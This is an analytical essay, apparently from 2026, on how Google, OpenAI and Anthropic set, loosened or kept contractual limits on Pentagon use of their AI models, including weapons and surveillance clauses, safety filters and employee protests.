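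When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, the agreement ruled out using its technology for "military or intelligence purposes", according to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whom Turner quotes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. In 2018 DeepMind also signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. "Support" covers more than "principal purpose" does, because selling a component can support a weapon even if the component has many other uses.

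### Defence work under the pledge

Google took on more government work while the list was in force. In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to public bodies there. Google has said the work is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". But *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) recounts that training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli state departments, including the Ministry of Defense, could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. Citing the New York Times and the Center for Constitutional Rights, Breese writes that the ministry used the tools to identify and surveil Palestinians. Under Google's principles, the company alone could decide whether this use violated "internationally accepted norms".

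Google and Amazon also agreed not to shut down their services in Israel or deny them to particular government entities. Google thus gave up its main way to enforce any terms there, three years after publishing its list.

Late in 2022 the Pentagon gave Google part of a $9 billion cloud-computing contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, as The Next Web notes. This probably did not breach the 2018 wording either, because the principal purpose of general-purpose storage and computing is not to injure people. But in May 2024 two hundred DeepMind employees, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter urging it to give up military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

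### February 2025: the list disappears

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the principles with three tenets, on innovation, responsible development and collaboration. *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, did not mention that Google had deleted a list of prohibitions. In the post, Google promised to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to judge each project by whether "the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks". It said it would also consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on general-purpose technology that was already widely available.

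The new wording replaced the 2018 list of forbidden categories with a standard that weighed good against harm. A manager who wanted to build a weapon could now admit that it was one and argue that it met the standard, instead of having to argue that it was not really a weapon.

Google gave several reasons for the change. It said that AI had grown from a niche research topic into something almost as pervasive as the mobile phone, and that democracies should lead in the "global competition taking place for AI leadership", with companies and governments working together to support national security. Hassabis, who co-wrote the post, added in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that many companies now had capable models and that much of the technology was "commoditized". He also said Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited",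 for example in defending against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. These last two reasons are in tension. If any of a dozen suppliers can provide a model, a refusal by Google deprives the military of little, but the military also has little need for Google's help.

Hassabis still opposed lethal autonomous weapons and trusted the company's committees and senior staff to think through the trade-offs. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he told Axios. In April 2025 he went further in Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, saying, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He explained that the fundamental thing had always been to weigh benefits against harms. He said this a year before the classified contract, though people sometimes quote it as management's answer to the protests of 2026.

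Hassabis's account is wrong as a description of the text. Google (2026), in its report on responsible AI, described the principles as ones "which we updated last year". Hassabis was partly right, because the 2018 principles also ruled out projects "likely to cause overall harm", and applying that phrase requires some weighing. But weapons and surveillance had their own entries on the list so that nobody would have to weigh them. His account resembles that of the judges Volokh describes, who present an extended rule as the old one.

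Turner objects that people commit to principles in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them when the benefits look large. Hassabis gave his biographer a serious answer to this. He said it was "not realistic to create bright‑line principles years in advance", because people would probably draw the lines in the wrong places. Nor did he expect a governance board to do the right thing "when it came to the crunch". He preferred to earn the trust of Google's leaders and take part in their decisions. This is the usual argument for standards rather than fixed rules in a fast-changing field. Turner replies that a person in that position faces the same pressure as a board would, with no transparency and with shares and friendships at stake.

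### From GenAI.mil to classified networks

According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, five months after its awards to Google and three other companies. The platform gave all defence personnel access to Google's Gemini chatbot. In March 2026, Google supplied Gemini agents for unclassified work by a workforce of about three million.

In late April Google amended its existing contract to cover classified networks, which the Pentagon uses for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. The contract is secret, so outsiders know its terms mainly from a report by The Information that cited a person familiar with the matter. But a Pentagon official confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the contract contains the "lawful use" language, as reported in *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

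Under the reported terms, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google gets no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

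### A standard without an enforcer

In the sentence about surveillance and weapons, "should not" expresses a wish rather than a prohibition. A drafter who meant to bind the customer would write "shall not". "Not intended for" only records what the parties had in mind. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee at least that the government would not use OpenAI's models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, but he found no such guarantee in Google's contract.

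The qualification weakens the sentence further. Because it comes at the end, a reader could apply it to surveillance as well as weapons, and conclude that mass surveillance of Americans is acceptable with appropriate supervision. The reported terms don't define "appropriate" or specify who decides what it means.

If an intelligence unit asks Gemini to rank two hundred men as likely combatants and the model refuses, the unit can ask Google to adjust the filter, and Google has to help. If a Google lawyer objects that a ten-minute review of the list is not appropriate oversight, the Pentagon can reply that the use is lawful and that Google has no veto. The contract's wording and the model's safety controls would normally each limit misuse if the other failed, but here the customer can have the controls changed and then interpret the wording itself.

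The lawyer would probably never hear of the case anyway, because classified networks are air-gapped (cut off from the public internet), and The Next Web reports that Google cannot see the queries or the outputs. Google described the deal as "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure". An API usually sends each request to the supplier's servers, where the supplier can check it, but Turner guesses that for classified work Google installs servers inside a government computing centre with no connection back to the company. His guess fits the isolation that classified systems require.

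The word "lawful" does not rule out mass surveillance. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can legally buy commercial data about Americans from brokers and have an AI system combine it, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance.

Google can say that it supplied a general product on what it calls "industry-standard practices and terms", and that Pentagon officials deny wanting either of the forbidden uses. One DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal conceded that today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone. The researcher worried more about the precedent, because Google would find it hard to tighten the terms later, when its models could do more. A non-binding sentence may also have some value as a record of what both sides said they intended. A congressional committee could quote it back at them, but only if the committee learned about a forbidden use.

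### The drone-swarm contest

Google's reviewers did refuse one military project that year. The company had entered a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, with software that would turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left," into instructions for the drones. Its proposal advanced, but on February 11, 2026, Google told the government that it was withdrawing. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing," but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

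The reviewers' decision counts in favour of case-by-case limits, because they turned down a weapon a year after Google dropped its ban on weapons. It also fits the 2025 test, which distinguishes bespoke work from general-purpose technology. Software for commanding a drone swarm is bespoke, and its purpose is clear from the proposal.

Under the classified contract, the reviewers could no longer weigh the benefits and harms of each use, because Google had sold access to a general model without learning what the uses would be. An officer might later use Gemini to help write control software for a drone swarm without the ethics reviewers seeing a proposal.

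Withdrawing from the contest also let Google refuse without sacrificing much. It gave up a chance at a prize, told the customer it was short of resources, and provoked no public dispute. But because the refusal was secret, it could not become a focal point for rival companies and most employees to rally around. The public learned of the withdrawal only in late April, when news of the classified deal was coming out.

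### The argument inside Google

Turner and other staff campaigned to stop the deal. This is his own account of the campaign, and he is open about his anger at the people he describes. On February 26, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, he urged colleagues in a DeepMind discussion channel to "stand strong with Anthropic", and more than 125 of them reacted with a heart. He then gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed the same lines.

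Turner's plan depended on Dean alone, because he thought Pichai could break up a group of senior people who threatened to resign together. A few large retention bonuses would leave the others unsure who was still committed. Dean was so important to Gemini that his threat to resign might be enough. In March Dean signed a court brief by AI professionals supporting Anthropic, and Turner had lunch with him, but nothing public suggests that Dean threatened to leave. Meanwhile, senior managers assured Turner that the leadership would never sign an "all lawful use" deal.

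Turner also wrote a 25-page alternative. Its weapons clause would have required "appropriate human control over each engagement". Compliance would be judged one use at a time, so this was also a standard, and it used the same vague word, "appropriate", as the contract Google signed. The alternative differed from that contract in how it would be enforced. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance. If the customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would see the legal memoranda explaining why a use was lawful, and could decline it. A review body of seven senior employees would advise on contracts, and if management overruled it, every AI employee would learn of this from a yearly report.

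In April Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to junior colleagues, and he never got a verdict. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused such terms, but argues that Google could then have turned down the contract.

On April 27 more than 600 employees wrote to Pichai. They asked Google to "reject any classified workloads", because otherwise harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". This limit was much clearer than the one in Turner's proposal. Anyone can tell whether a network is classified, and a company can follow the rule without monitoring its customer. But it would also have ruled out harmless classified work, such as translating cables or scheduling repairs, and Turner, who signed the letter, did not think it was the right limit. The Next Web reports that more than twenty directors, senior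 directors and vice presidents also signed, and that a third of the signatories stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation.

News of the deal broke almost at once. Turner heard about it in a group chat at 11:45 p.m. and says Google never announced it internally. The company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. In *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, Google told Axios that it remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". The contract uses nearly the same wording.

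The letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, against more than 4,000 for the Maven petition. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that Google had made organising harder after 2018 by shutting down internal mailing lists and its internal social network. At DeepMind in Britain, 98% of those who voted chose to join two trade unions, according to Stan (2026). The unions asked for recognition and wanted Google to end the Israeli and US militaries' use of its AI, AFP reported in *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

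Turner's last day at Google was June 9. A Google director resigned the same month, protesting that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). By August, several employees had publicly said they resigned because of the April deal (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Dean also left in August, to start a company, but Turner notes that nothing public links his departure to the Pentagon.

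Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who worked on electricity grids, stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on October 20. She objected to Google's work for Israel as well as the Pentagon contract, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She spoke out despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage the company. Early in November, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce that clause against former employees who criticise it, according to Breese. This could matter for the limit because outsiders depend on insiders to learn how Google applies it.

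### Slope, competition or politics

The Next Web calls each of Google's steps between 2018 and 2026 "individually defensible" but the trajectory indefensible. Gemini's spread from a chatbot to agents and then to classified networks fits this pattern, in which people tolerate each change because it is small. The pattern doesn't fit what happened in February 2025, when in a single day Google dropped its whole list of AI uses it had pledged to avoid, and Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the decision.

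Volokh's cost-lowering slope fits the later steps better, because by April 2026 Google already had a contract to amend and a product on the Pentagon's computers. This explains why the extension was easy, but not its terms. Google could have offered the same connection on stricter terms, and "any lawful government purpose" was the Pentagon's wording, which it had told its AI suppliers in January to accept by July. The balance of power inside Google also shifted, though for the opposite of the reason Volokh gives. After the staff won in 2018, management made organising harder, so the successful refusal helped to weaken the next one.

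Competition, the reason Google gave, explains less than it seems to. In 2018 Google also had a rival, Palantir, that was willing to take over Maven, and Google refused the work anyway. The direct revenue was also small. The July 2025 award was worth at most $200 million, less than 0.1% of the $240 billion order backlog Pichai announced in 2026.

Political change fits the timing better. Google deleted its list about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, speculated that the company feared the new administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, but said he had no inside information. Political pressure is a more convincing explanation for April 2026. By then the government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms, and OpenAI and xAI had signed. Turner points out that Google also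 had large government contracts and antitrust cases to worry about. Google was a major investor in Anthropic but, unlike Microsoft, filed no brief supporting it. None of this proves a motive, and Google has never cited fear of retaliation as a reason.

Google's decision in 2018 to drop Maven, a contract worth a few million dollars, had given it some protection until then. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials still hesitated to rely on the company because it might drop a contract again.

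The 2018 list probably would not have stopped the April contract, even if Google had kept it. Gemini is a general-purpose model whose principal purpose is not to injure anyone, so a company lawyer could have approved the sale without changing the list. The surveillance clause would have been harder to get around, but to enforce it, somebody at Google would still have had to know what the Pentagon was doing with the model. Google wrote the list with single-purpose products in mind, such as a drone-swarm controller, and in 2026 its reviewers still turned that kind of project down.

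## OpenAI: from a ban on military use to limits tied to existing law

OpenAI's first limit on military work was broader than Google's and easier to apply. Until January 10, 2024, the usage policy for ChatGPT and the company's other products banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. It covered an army planning an attack, whatever the army's reasons. The rewritten policy OpenAI published on that date told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but dropped "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI called the new page "clearer" and "more readable" but did not announce the deletion.

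Niko Felix, a company spokesperson, told the outlet that a principle like "Don't harm others" was "broad yet easily grasped". He would not say whether it ruled out all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, could use OpenAI's products to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property.

OpenAI explained the change to Army Technology by saying that the old policy left unclear whether some of its work was allowed. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. An exception for defensive cybersecurity would have solved this problem, but OpenAI removed the general ban on military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, pointed out that a ban on weapons alone still allows a company to supply the command systems used with them.

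The old ban may already have been weak. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and by January 2024 military staff appeared to be using custom chatbots on its platform for paperwork.

### From drone defence to "all lawful uses"

On December 4, 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. The two companies would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). The old ban would fairly clearly have prohibited this work, but it was debatable whether the new usage policy did. A system that shoots down drones is arguably a weapon, and it destroys property. But it also protects people, and the model might only spot the drone.

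The Pentagon announced OpenAI's $200 million contract in June 2025, a month before its joint announcement about all four suppliers. OpenAI's examples of the work were health care for military families, purchasing data and cyber defence. The Pentagon's statement, quoted in CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Awards $200 mn AI Contract to OpenAI* (2025), described prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI also said that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies, so on paper the company still decided what the military could do with its models.

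OpenAI gave up that position on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that the company accepted "all lawful uses" there in February 2026, after months of deliberation about how employees would react. Some employees supported the deal because they didn't want to give xAI's chatbot, Grok, an advantage. OpenAI kept its ordinary safeguards, so military users got the same version as everyone else, and ChatGPT could still refuse some prompts. Any limit on lawful uses of ChatGPT on the platform now depended on those safeguards.

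### A limit that the customer can rewrite

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026. A few hours earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that Anthropic, which had refused to drop its own red lines, was a supply chain risk. This designation lets the government exclude a supplier's products from sensitive systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

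The next day OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The post also quotes parts of the contract, which set narrower limits.

The contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the Pentagon from using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI's public red line has no such condition. The Pentagon therefore promises little more than to follow rules that already bind it. The word "independently" weakens the promise further, because having a person relay the model's orders may be enough to comply. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called the text "all lawful use" followed by "window dressing".

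The main policy on the subject is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to the department's summary, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve every strike. The Pentagon therefore decides how much judgement is appropriate, and so how much the contract forbids.

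The Pentagon can also change the policy. Suppose commanders at a base want OpenAI's model to direct armed drones against approaching vehicles, and Pentagon policy requires an officer to approve each attack. The contract then forbids the model to act alone. A year later, the Pentagon revises the policy so that an officer only has to switch the system on each morning. If the contract follows current policy, the model may attack on its own for the rest of the day, even though nobody has amended the contract or asked OpenAI for an exception.

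OpenAI replies in its post that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to current standards even if those laws and policies change. Katrina Mulligan, who heads the company's national security partnerships, said OpenAI intended "applicable law" to mean the law "at the time the contract is signed".

The published wording probably does not achieve this. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that a contract's references to law normally mean the law in force when someone acts under the contract. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), savings banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable statutes", and the Supreme Court took this to include statutes passed later. Lawyers who want to fix the law at the date of signing write an explicit freezing clause. Such clauses are found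 mainly in international investment agreements, and OpenAI has not published one.

Some of the other precedents that Howard and Versweyveld cite are less relevant. In one, a railway gave a couple free travel for life in 1871 to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court refused to make the railway honour the couple's. The case shows that a contract cannot override a later prohibition, whereas OpenAI is worried that a later policy might permit more. If the Pentagon relaxed its weapons policy, it could comply with both the new policy and a stricter contract by keeping OpenAI's model out of those weapons. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that even an explicit freezing clause would bind the US government. It would have been simpler to write the requirement directly into the contract instead of referring to policy, for example by stating that a named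 officer must approve each attack.

The best evidence for OpenAI's reading is that the contract cites the directive as "dtd 25 January 2023", which could mean that the 2023 version applies even if the directive is later replaced. But that date appears in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment, while the sentence that limits autonomous weapons mentions only "Department policy", with no date. The rest of the contract is secret and might support OpenAI's reading.

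On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about any revision that sped up testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. A new directive could require less human control. OpenAI's model would then stay under the 2023 requirements only if the company's reading of the contract is right.

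### The surveillance wording of March 2

The February 28 text had a more specific gap on surveillance. It barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", in line with existing law. But the phone locations and other personal data that brokers sell may not count as private, because anyone can buy them. The Defense Intelligence Agency had bought phone location data without a warrant, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. In 2018 the Supreme Court had required a warrant to get location records from phone companies, but the agency interpreted the ruling as not covering purchases.

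When someone asked Mulligan whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse such data at scale, she answered that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". Senator Ron Wyden, who had exposed several of these programmes, said the Pentagon had been doing it for years, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*.

The public reacted quickly. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. On March 2, OpenAI published new terms.

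| | February 28 | March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden activity | "unconstrained monitoring" | "domestic surveillance", including "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" |
| Information covered | "private information" | also "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| Intention | not mentioned | only "intentionally" or "deliberate" |
| Agencies such as the NSA | no exclusion | excluded unless there is a new agreement |

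The stricter March wording forbids buying Americans' phone locations in order to track them, which the February wording might have allowed. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, acknowledged that the original had "left legitimate questions unanswered". *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) attributes the amendment to the backlash rather than to any formal legal review. OpenAI had published the clauses, which probably helped because critics could point to the exact words that left the gap.

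The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another gap. Suppose an analyst has bought phone records for a whole city and asks the model to find everyone who has been near a foreign suspect, and the results include 3,000 Americans. The Pentagon can say that it was tracking the foreigner and came across the Americans incidentally, which the government has long maintained is legal. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines surveillance to include foreseeable by-products or sets rules for handling them. But some reference to intention is hard to avoid, because without it the Pentagon could breach the contract every time an American's name turned up in a foreign official's email.

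The exclusion of the NSA (the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications) is much closer to a bright-line rule, because OpenAI only has to know which agency is using the system to apply it. But the company did not quote contract language for this exclusion. It said the Pentagon had "affirmed" it. Mulligan also said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

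Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the contract contained the exclusion, because such an exclusion would keep the model out of intelligence work that the military needed for its war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. The exclusion's scope depends on which bodies count as intelligence agencies. Poulson has written about an OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, which has long shared a commander with the NSA.

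On March 3, Axios' sources said the parties had not yet formally signed the revision, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). OpenAI later told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflected all three red lines. OpenAI's page about the agreement lists no further amendment. The March 2 additions dealt only with surveillance and left the weapons clause unchanged.

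### Cloud servers, filters and cleared staff

OpenAI relies on more than the wording. It argues that its red lines are more enforceable than Anthropic's were because it controls how the model runs.

The model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI does not supply copies for "edge devices", such as a computer on board a drone. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need such a copy. That is true of a drone that has to keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio, but a drone with a working connection could receive its targets from a distant server. The cloud-only rule is still a clear and useful limit, because an inspector can check where the software is installed without debating what it is for.

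OpenAI also runs the safety stack itself, including classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers into permitted and forbidden. It says it can update the classifiers and independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. It claims much more control here than Google, which reportedly has to adjust its filters when the government asks. A working filter can stop a forbidden use before it happens, whereas a contract usually helps only afterwards. Tillipman explains that a supplier in a dispute under an ordinary federal contract must normally keep working, and may get money months or years later. The AI companies' agreements are probably of a more flexible kind, in which even this dispute procedure applies only if the parties have agreed to it.

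A filter can act only on what it can detect. If a user uploads the overnight locations of 500 phones and asks for a list of home addresses, the data may not show whether the user is looking for members of a foreign militia or people who attended a protest in Ohio. Anthropic's filter had a similar problem when it refused requests from disease researchers.

Security-cleared OpenAI employees might know more about the context. The February 27 contract amendment provides for company engineers to work alongside government staff, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, which run military operations. An engineer there could notice a forbidden use, but would also be responsible for making the system useful to the commander, and secrecy rules would make it hard to tell the public. The amendment's "System Oversight" section may set out what the company can do in such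 a case, but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents it received, so OpenAI may have obtained something those companies did not.

Tillipman also asks what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the stack, while the contract allows "all lawful purposes". In a January strategy memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

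Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. If Altman is right, OpenAI can keep its filters as long as its models are clearly better than a more compliant competitor's, but it could lose that lead when a rival releases its next model.

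NSPM-11 may further limit OpenAI's control over its filters. The memorandum calls for contracts that bar suppliers from "disabling or degrading" mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Pentagon could argue that a new filter that blocks targeting requests degrades the system.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

A document released later in 2026 suggests that the Pentagon had already tried to bargain over the safety stack. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of the contract, numbered P00003, that requires the company, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The contract defines these as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates".

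OpenAI said it had never agreed to such language. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be a Pentagon draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That statement is narrower than OpenAI's, since it would be true even if the phrase had been in an earlier version no longer in force.

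There is some evidence against the explanation that the document with the phrase was a draft. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document with the phrase was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that confirmation, and within days said the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, which has no obvious bearing on what the released papers contain.

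A signed version without the phrase would support OpenAI's account. The February 27 amendment has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

Even if the phrase had been in the signed contract, it would not prove that OpenAI had dropped its red lines. A military model could rank targets for air strikes, which the commercial version of ChatGPT declines to do, and still refuse to spy on Americans. But Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". According to OpenAI, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse and withdrew the request when the company objected.

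## Anthropic: two prohibitions kept and the others given up

Anthropic had loosened its limits for military users before it became known for refusing the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies began using its model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners' platforms. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material, which the commercial version may refuse.

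### Different terms for government users

According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of its lawsuits against the Pentagon, the company has never provided a Claude model to a customer without a usage policy. Anthropic gave the government its own addendum to that policy, with looser terms that allowed intelligence work and offensive cyber operations. Such operations might black out a city or disable a radar station, so Anthropic was clearly not trying to prevent every harmful use. But the terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

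Anthropic says the Pentagon did not object to those two prohibitions when it began using Claude Gov. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, later told officials that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation. This suggests that nobody had tested them. A customer that doesn't want to do what a contract forbids has no reason to ask for an exception, so this early stability is weak evidence that Anthropic would keep the prohibitions under pressure.

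### Most of the list goes

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, the Pentagon began pressing Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to drop the same two, according to the undisputed facts in an August 2026 order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

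This was erosion by amendment, and measured by the number of restrictions, the Pentagon got most of what it wanted. If Volokh is right about political momentum, the concession could have encouraged the Pentagon to expect the rest. Anthropic therefore needed a stopping point that did not look temporary. If it had kept, say, five restrictions out of twelve, the Pentagon could easily have asked why not four. Prohibitions on two practices that most people can picture came closer to what Schelling called a focal point, and employees of Google and OpenAI could support the same two prohibitions without having read the contract.

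Anthropic's two prohibitions were red lines, but they were bright-line rules only for extreme cases. A senior administration official said there was considerable grey area around both categories, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Suppose the Army wants Claude to search the public posts of 5,000 Americans who live near a missile base and flag possible threats. One lawyer could call this base security and another could call it mass surveillance, because "mass" doesn't specify a number. Both would probably agree that a programme covering every phone in the country would violate the prohibition.

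### Amodei's reasons

Between December 4, 2025 and March 4, 2026, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. To justify the prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare, Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. For the surveillance prohibition, he pointed to the gaps in existing law and warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

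In an email on January 15, Amodei said the proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave" and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. This is a modest argument for a supplier to make, because it requires knowing the product's limits but not how to run a military operation.

However, an argument based on reliability can stop applying as models improve. If a later version of Claude passed every test of target recognition, the Pentagon could fairly ask Anthropic to reconsider the weapons ban. The surveillance ban is less vulnerable, because a more capable model would make it easier to watch a whole population, which strengthens one of the reasons for the ban. Anthropic also said that giving up the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", a reason that did not depend on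 the current state of the technology. In an essay that January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies.

On February 24, Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in Washington. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government.

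Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept. He added that the company had never opposed a specific operation or tried to restrict the military's use of Claude "in an ad hoc manner". He was defending limits that a company sets in advance. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so he was asking it to accept the two exclusions or stop using Claude.

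### The telephone call

Michael remembered a different kind of limit. In a court declaration dated March 24, 2026, he described a negotiating meeting on December 4, at which he said Anthropic's leaders "expressed that DoW would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get authorisation for an exception to one of their red lines. ("DoW" is the Department of War.)

An earlier report, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), describes what is probably the same conversation. According to the report, Michael asked Amodei in early December whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar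 with Anthropic's view said the company had offered to exempt missile defence from the ban. An Anthropic spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said every draft of the company's contract language would have allowed missile defence "and similar uses".

With a written exemption, Anthropic would decide once, before any attack, and an officer could look up the answer. If the officer had to telephone instead, Anthropic would decide during the attack, and the officer would depend on whoever picked up. No sensible commander would plan a defence that relied on such a call. If missiles were due to land in 12 minutes, and it took four minutes to reach an executive with the right clearance and five to explain the situation, three would be left for everything else.

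Telephone approval would also have turned the weapons ban into a standard, because the executive on the line would have to weigh the danger against Anthropic's reasons for the ban, under extreme pressure to say yes. After agreeing to stop a missile, the company could hardly refuse to stop a bomber, and a request to attack the bomber's base might follow. A written exemption can grow too, since "similar uses" is vague, but someone would have to widen it in a contract negotiation, not during an emergency.

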